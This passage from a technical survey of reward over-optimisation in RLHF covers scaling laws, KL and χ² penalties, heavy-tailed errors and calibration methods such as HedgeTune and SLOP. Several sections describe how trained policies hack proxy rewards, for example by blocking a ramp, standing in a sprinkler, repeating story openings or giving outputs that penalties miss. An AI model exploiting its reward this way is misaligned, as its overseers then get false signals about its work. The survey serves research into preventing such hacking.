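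The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The 2022 study compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. It samples n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

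The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The starting policy spreads its answers evenly over u, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n there,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 ≈ 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00 ≈ 10.0 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

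### The shape of the decline

With both methods the gold reward typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants with different values for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

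| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the value of d at which the score peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the formula for reinforcement learning holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

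With larger proxies, the gold reward declined later and more gradually. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size while β fell as the proxy grew, and the peak is very sensitive to β. In a hypothetical case with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training it on 8,000 different ones clearly helped. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as wide.

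Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals a Gaussian gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward still adds half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward can fall only if the errors differ from this, for instance if they have heavy tails or grow on unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues think unfamiliar answers were mainly to blame, and they take the smaller β of the larger proxies as a sign that those proxies are more robust to such answers.

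The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh data would be worth. If developers divide a run into k stages and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons for each, every stage covers a distance of d/k, and the stages add up to

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from retraining. The calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up.

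### What the KL penalty changed

None of these reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and plotted both rewards against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed the same curve whatever the penalty's strength, but a strongly penalised run settled at a smaller divergence. Stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward, so they describe the penalty's effect as equivalent to early stopping.

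At any given KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones. This fits the theory of the reward-tilted distribution, which has the highest average proxy reward of any distribution at the same KL. (If another distribution had more, it would also score better on the penalised objective, which the tilted distribution maximises.) A penalised run moves toward that optimum, while an unpenalised run can pass through policies with less proxy reward for their KL. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. A penalised run needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and its best gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. In this experiment the penalty limited how far training went and did nothing else to prevent reward hacking.

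Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They had seen some evidence of this and had mostly used PPO's defaults.

Gao and colleagues' runs without an explicit KL penalty were still partly constrained, because PPO discourages large changes between each updated policy and a recent version of itself. This acts as an implicit KL penalty on each step. It limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total, and in practice it makes the KL divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why this indirect effect seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

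### Does the explicit penalty add anything?

On the simplest reading of the 2022 result, the KL penalty adds nothing, and developers could drop it and stop training at a chosen KL. Hubinger and colleagues read the result differently. They argue that training needs some limit on KL, because many rewards make sense only up to a point, but that the form of the limit probably matters little. Stopping at a chosen KL is one such limit, and PPO's limit on each step is another.

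The data fit both readings because every run had PPO's built-in restraint. The two readings imply different results for an algorithm without that restraint. Removing the explicit penalty could then remove the only limit, and the unpenalised PPO runs went well past their peaks even with the restraint.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a penalised policy earns more proxy reward than an unpenalised one at the same KL, so the two policies must differ. The penalised policy may therefore generalise differently, and an average gold score would not reveal this.

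A commenter in an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argued that the KL penalty's equivalence with early stopping should break down for very large, well-trained proxies. Such a proxy would nearly match the gold model, so more proxy reward at a given KL would have to mean more gold reward. This seems right, and it suggests that an explicit penalty is more useful when the proxy is better. The commenter conceded that in practice the proxy is usually much weaker than what it stands in for.

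### Why KL is a poor measure across methods

Gold reward rose and then fell over a much larger range of KL with PPO than with best-of-n, about ten times larger according to Lambert. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO began with a wider gap between the rewards and reached a higher peak.

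KL also measures changes unrelated to the reward. Suppose the starting policy makes 20 independent wording choices in each answer, each between two equally likely options, and training fixes all of them. That adds 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, more than the KL of best-of-60,000 sampling, and need not affect the proxy or true reward. A small, targeted change can also alter the policy's behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms, though it still gave clean trends within a single algorithm.

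### Later experiments

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, extended the set-up by adding 25% noise to the preference labels, to make them more like human ones. They trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores. With PPO, this always reduced over-optimisation, and combining this better proxy with a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. With a penalty of 0.01, they could train for 10,000 steps and stay close to the best result, so they no longer needed to stop early.

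In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods. These train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The loss comes from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution, and its coefficient still controls how strongly the generator is held close to the reference model. They trained summarisers of three sizes with seven values of that coefficient, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

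The win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. Under weak constraints, most of the largest models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula is instead a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL. That form fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than the logarithmic term.

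Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length explained more of the change in the models' probabilities when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features first. If so, much of the small change that a strong penalty allows may be superficial.

In creative writing, a strong KL penalty limited real gains. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. They trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which smaller judge models picked the better of two newly generated stories. They tested five KL coefficients from 0.1 to 0.002, and the gold judge rated stories best under the weakest penalty. In the runs with KL records, the peak Elo rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as the penalty weakened. These runs were short and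 may have ended before any decline. The surviving KL records had been smoothed, so it is unclear from them whether the gold rating depended on KL alone.

Longer runs at a coefficient of 0.02 did show a decline. One policy, trained by a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, peaked at 803 and ended at 501. Raychev and colleagues also found a weakness in the gold method. At the peak of another run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can miss repetition across hundreds of prompts, so a policy can get a high gold rating even if human readers would soon tire of its stories.

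### How much KL the data can support

If the penalty mostly determines where training stops, developers need to know where that should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the average gain of a policy at K nats to

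K/t + tσ²/2.

This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL divergence of ten nats can therefore raise the true reward by at most about 4.5 standard deviations, however good the proxy is.

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The best of N Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the combined bound is

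σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more KL cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation. A 500-fold increase in data justifies only about ln(500) ≈ 6.2 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward rose roughly with √(log M). Growth with log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation in the main test compared with 99.2% for √(log M), while growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and trained no policy. Because PPO uses KL so differently, a KL budget in nats from these experiments would not apply directly to PPO.

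### Tuning the strength on a few true rewards

A more direct approach is to measure the true reward on a small sample and use it to set how strongly to optimise. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge model that is too expensive to use all the time.

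The principle is easiest to see for the reward-tilted distribution. Write it as π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(λr(y)), where λ is 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. When λ increases slightly, log π(y) changes in proportion to r(y) minus its average. It follows that

d/dλ E[true reward] = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

with the covariance taken over the outputs of the current distribution. Optimisation helps for as long as the two rewards still vary together on what the generator now produces, and it should stop when the covariance reaches zero. A positive covariance at λ = 0, the condition in *Correlated Proxies*, guarantees only that the first small step helps.

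HedgeTune searches for the zero numerically for best-of-n, a soft version that picks among n answers with probability proportional to exp(λr), and a version that draws n at random and comes very close to the tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as the strength increases, which would make the search safe, but the theorem is too broad as stated. With u again the proxy percentile, a true reward of 1 + sin(log(−log u)) is bounded and never negative, yet its average under best-of-n rises and falls repeatedly as n grows. The average does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

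One test used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except on its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With the top 5% affected, the tuned soft method earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences with 25% label noise, and 12,600 scored answers to each of 800 prompts. The tuned soft method reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later fall, though HedgeTune only finds the peak and does not raise it. When the proxy was always at odds with the gold reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

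*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) introduces the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), which samples from a distribution proportional to ρ(y)ᵃ exp(b·r(y)) and tunes both a and b on examples with known true rewards. Raising a above 1 gives more weight to the reference model's likelier answers. HedgeTune is essentially the case where a is fixed at 1 and b cannot be negative.

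They tested SLOP on multiple-choice science questions, pairing a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. The model alone scored 63.4% when sampled and 66.1% when it gave its most likely answer. With 200 calibration questions and b kept at zero or above, performance declined gradually toward these baselines as the proxy got worse, while following the proxy alone produced more and more wrong answers. When b was allowed to be negative and the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the tuned b became negative. SLOP then avoided the answers the proxy favored, which no ordinary KL penalty can do.

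The method can also pool several language models by using their log-probabilities as scores. It was tested on grade-school mathematics problems with four models and 200 calibration questions. Picking the answer with the highest pooled score raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n. For Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, SLOP reached 84.3% and best-of-n 84.5%. These gains are more evidence about combining models than about resisting a hacked reward. In both experiments the calibration questions came from the same test set as the evaluation questions, so the results do not show how well the weights would work on unfamiliar tasks.

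Both methods choose among answers from a fixed model, which makes calibration easy. A pool of 12,600 answers can simulate best-of-n up to n = 12,600, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model and write answers that no such pool contains, so developers would need new true-reward scores as training proceeds. A preset schedule for the penalty avoids the need for new scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty that weakened in stages beat a fixed one, though periodically resetting the reference model worked better still.

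## How a generator can hack the reward at a small distance from the reference

A KL budget makes sense only if a generator close to the reference model cannot gain much from the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this holds for some kinds of error and fails for others. If enormous errors are common enough, some generators can earn any amount of proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true reward.

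### Heavy and light tails

The proxy reward of an output is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The upper tail of each quantity is F̄(t), the probability that it exceeds t on an output of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if e^(at)·F̄(t) grows without limit for every a > 0, so F̄(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A tail of t⁻² is heavy, while exponential and Gaussian tails are light.

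Their first theorem covers any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is a generator whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of the outputs that score above t from q = F̄(t) to p = c/t. Scale all of those outputs up by one factor and all the others down by another. The average rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores above t. The divergence is

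KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

As t increases, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If the tail is heavy, ln(p/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero while the gain stays at c or more. For c = 1,000 the figures are:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above t | KL in nats if F̄(t) = t⁻² | KL in nats if F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
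| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the probability of an output scoring above a million rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³. The first term of the divergence is 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.021, and the second subtracts 0.001, which leaves about 0.02 nats. This shift raises the average proxy reward to at least 1,000. The actual figure is about 2,000, because outputs above t have an average score of 2t under this tail.

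With the exponential tail, no other distribution reaches the same average reward with a much smaller divergence from the reference. The reward-tilted distribution has the smallest divergence of any with its average reward, and at an average of 1,000 that divergence is still 992 nats. With a Gaussian tail and a standard deviation of 1, the same average would require 500,000 nats.

Increasing β does not help when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference distribution ρ, because the sum Z = Σ ρ(y)exp(r(y)/β) is infinite for every β. The reward-tilted distribution therefore does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum. A language model can in principle implement the whole construction, since suitable next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete texts.

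Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly at a small divergence, and that the possible rise tends to zero as the divergence does. The true reward need not fall either, because 99.9% of the outputs in the middle row keep their old relative probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* counts behavior as reward hacking only if it loses true reward compared with the base policy, so such a generator might not qualify. It would do real harm only if the rare outputs were very bad.

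These theorems prove that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. An output with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model would almost certainly not appear in a million samples, so training would have to reach it through intermediate outputs with rising scores. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. They also argue informally that under a fixed cap on the KL divergence, the true reward would probably stay near its starting level. Making a rare hack more extreme adds reward for little extra divergence, so a generator at the cap can gain reward by giving up quality elsewhere.

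### What independence contributes

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent of each other on the reference model's outputs, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal generator's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

This follows from the formula for the tilted distribution, where the factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, exp(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, which is tilted only by exp(V/β). The theorem needs lighter tails than it states. With an exponential tail of e⁻ᵗ, Z is infinite for any β of 1 or less, so there is no optimal generator.

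The tails matter in the same way without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail, the average true reward of these outputs returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. Suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻² for large t, and the true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. An error then exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, while the true reward exceeds even 10 with probability below 10⁻²³. Almost every output that scores above 100 does so because of an error.

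Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and that obvious ways of weakening it make the theorems false. In one of their examples, the true reward is Gaussian with variance 1. The proxy's error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so the average true reward of the selected outputs levels off at 1 however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0.)

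### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, but Starling's were ambiguous because one extreme value could have indicated a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic reference, Starling's scores looked roughly Gaussian.

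Sampling 16,000 texts gives almost no information about outputs with a probability of one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, using an automated method developed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. A generator that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference, and its average reward would rise by only 0.019. (The paper gives 0.026, which does not match its other figures.) A generator at the same distance could instead produce only the top-scoring one in 600,000 of the reference model's outputs.

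These results suggest that policies do not usually hack learned reward models through catastrophic Goodhart. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall when they trained against reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent, so outputs with large errors tend to be worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

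The theorems are more worrying for rewards taken directly from the world. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded by profit could meet their conditions. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Programmers who train agents on Atari games clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. This causes less trouble where the score was only a stand-in for the real goal.

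Pass rates on software tests and marks out of ten have fixed limits, so they cannot have heavy tails. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. This rules out unlimited gains at a tiny divergence but offers little protection against hacks that already have appreciable probability under the reference model.

### A bound that uses χ² divergence

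*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which puts far more weight on outputs that have become much more likely. The paper treats the generator as a policy that takes actions in a sequence of states. It describes the policy by its occupancy measure μ(s, a), the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. In ordinary chat training, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

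A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let T be the average true reward and P the average proxy reward, σ_T and σ_P the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and Δ the change from the base policy to the new one. The main theorem states that

ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r)·[ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

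where χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)²/μ_base, summed over all states and actions.

The proof starts by standardising both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is the proxy minus r times the true reward, which has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) to the gain in proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

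Suppose r = 0.6 and the new policy has χ² = 0.25. Then √(1 − r²) = 0.8, and the proxy reward can have risen by at most √0.25 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it rose by the full 0.5, the true reward rose by at least (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations. If it rose by only 0.3, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.17.

The same inequality rules out the construction of Kwa and colleagues, provided the proxy has a finite variance. Raising the average proxy reward by 1,000 standard deviations requires a χ² divergence of at least a million, whatever the shape of the tail. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself. In the middle row of the table above, the extreme outputs became a billion times likelier. The logarithm of that ratio is only 21, and because these outputs make up 0.1% of the total, the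 KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The χ² divergence is a million. (A tail of exactly t⁻² has infinite variance, so the theorem itself does not cover that case. It does cover a tail of t⁻³, which also allows cheap hacks under KL.)

This protection also blocks useful changes. Making a behaviour of probability p certain requires a χ² divergence of at least 1/p − 1, compared with ln(1/p) for KL. For something the reference model does once in 22,000 outputs, the minimum is about 22,000 for χ² and 10 for KL. A χ² penalty is therefore best suited to a reference model that already behaves well fairly often. Teaching a weak model something it almost never gets right would be very hard under this penalty.

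The theorem leads to a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P·√(1 − r²). Choosing the base policy makes the bound zero, so a policy that exactly maximises this objective cannot have less true reward than the base policy. It may not have more, though. The paper constructs cases where a better policy exists but no policy can make the bound positive.

The right λ depends on r, and measuring r requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. For a reward model trained to predict numerical ratings, the paper shows that r is at least 1 − ε if the model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. This error must also be measured on the base policy's outputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that this method trains against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee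 for the wider class of proxies with the same correlation. Its alternative trains the policy for the worst proxy in that class.

### Actions and the states they lead to

In tasks with many steps, a small change in the actions can lead to very different states. One of the environments in *Correlated Proxies* simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but it can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

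The paper proves that penalising the average divergence between action distributions cannot rule out reward hacking in general. For any penalty based on one of a broad family of divergences, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective while losing true reward. The proof uses a policy that doubles its small chance of leaving a good state. If that chance rises from 1% to 2% per step, the KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.004 nats, but the probability of still being in the good state after 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%.

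The proof relies on averaging the divergence over the steps. If the penalty sums the KL divergences instead, the total is at least the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. The paper shows that the two are equal for a language model writing a single response, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The usual KL penalty in chat training therefore already penalizes divergence in occupancy, and only the change from KL to χ² is new in that setting. The researchers expect the distinction to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

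### Results in five environments

The researchers compared the penalties in five environments, three of which come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

In the traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward favours short journeys but the proxy rewards high average speed, so an unpenalised policy parks a car on the ramp so that the highway traffic keeps moving fast. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown levels, the proxy leaves out political costs, and the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward measures the patient's health, the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin, and the base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

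For the chat experiment, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The last environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. To make the base policy, the researchers trained a robot on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time.

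The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. The researchers tried occupancy penalties on states alone and on states with actions, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
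| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 7.07 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up much worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalties on actions prevented this, but did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulations. In the diabetes simulation, the χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers had tuned each penalty to its best strength, so a better stopping point cannot explain this advantage over action penalties. They did not test stopping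 an unpenalised run early, which did as well as a KL penalty in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

The choice between KL and χ² mattered less than whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy. χ² on occupancy did much better than KL on occupancy only in the tomato environment. It did slightly better in traffic and diabetes, and worse in the pandemic simulation, where every penalty left most of the possible improvement unrealised.

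The two best scores in the chat experiment were close, at 16.94 and 16.81, but χ² was much less sensitive to its strength. It beat the base policy at all five strengths tested between 0.0008 and 0.08, a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at only two of nine. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o mini, the χ² runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons with the base policy. Four of the five KL runs did about as well, but the other hacked the reward and won only 11.9%. Even the successful runs barely beat the base policy, so this experiment is stronger evidence about avoiding collapse than about improving a chat model.

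The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. Developers who cannot do that would benefit from a penalty that works over a wide range of strengths, which may be the best practical reason to use χ².

### Estimating the divergence

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so developers can calculate how much more likely training has made a sampled response. There is no such formula for how often a policy visits a state, so for the other four environments the researchers trained a discriminator, a second network that tells the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is enough to estimate either divergence.

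The χ² estimate exponentiates the discriminator's output, so a small error in that output can become a very large error in the penalty. The researchers capped the penalty at each step because training crashed otherwise. They also dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². These adjustments weaken the penalty on the behaviour that has become most unusual. The theorem does not cover them, because it applies to the exact divergence.

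χ² is hard to estimate even when the ratio for each output is known exactly. In the earlier example, the generator moves 0.1% of its outputs above a score of a million. A batch of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated χ² would then be close to zero instead of a million. Even in a larger batch, dropping the top 1% of values would remove these outputs. A KL estimate would miss them too, but would be only 0.02 nats too low. In a real run, the hack usually becomes common gradually, so the penalty can take effect before the ratios are this extreme.

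### Distance inside the reward model

In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues proposed in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* to measure distance in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from a response before scoring it. They argue that a KL penalty restricts every word choice, including harmless rewording, and that a penalty on the representation leaves the generator more freedom.

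They first trained a reward model, InfoRM, to discard information that does not help to predict human preferences. They then ran it on responses from the reference model and recorded the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the representations. During training, the reward for a response with representation s falls by γ times its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures how unusual a response is, allowing for how much the reference model's responses vary in each direction. A shift of 1 counts as 0.1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, and as 10 where it is 0.1.

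Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked (for instance, overcautious, off-topic or repetitive ones) lay much further from the mean in InfoRM's representation than normal responses did. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking.

Miao and colleagues then trained policies against InfoRM with the new penalty, with a KL penalty or with no penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare their responses. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy trained with the new penalty won and lost. The rest were ties. The "helpful" prompts are ordinary requests, and the "harmless" prompts test whether a model avoids doing harm.

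| Model | Against KL, helpful | Against KL, harmless | Against no penalty, helpful | Against no penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 |

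The new penalty outperformed KL most on helpful prompts, where training against InfoRM showed no obvious hacking even without a penalty. KL probably did worse there because it held back real improvements. On harmless prompts, where some hacking remained, the new penalty was clearly better than no penalty but only slightly better than KL. These results suggest that the new penalty protects against hacking about as well as KL while limiting useful training less.

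The evidence has gaps. The study had no gold reward model, so GPT-4 both judged the responses and identified the hacks. Miao and colleagues also propose treating a high share of outlying responses as a sign that training should stop. They report that this share stays low under their penalty, but this is expected because the penalty directly reduces the distance that defines an outlier.

The method also relies on the reward model, whose errors it is meant to limit. If the reward model represents a flattering answer in the same way as a helpful one, the flattering answer gets the same high score and no extra penalty. Like the KL penalty, the method treats the reference model's typical responses as the safe region, so an answer much better than those may count as an outlier.

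### Distance from the reward model's training data

Researchers originally kept the policy near the reference model because the reward model is most reliable on outputs like its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses that data as the reference instead. In this paper, a response is supported if each of its tokens, given the tokens before it, has a probability above zero in the distribution of the reward model's training responses. The method gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value during training and does not penalise supported ones, however far they take the policy from its starting point.

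A test of this idea compared responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with a gold reward model on which response was better in 75.9% of pairs when the training-run response was supported and 58.1% when it was not; guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

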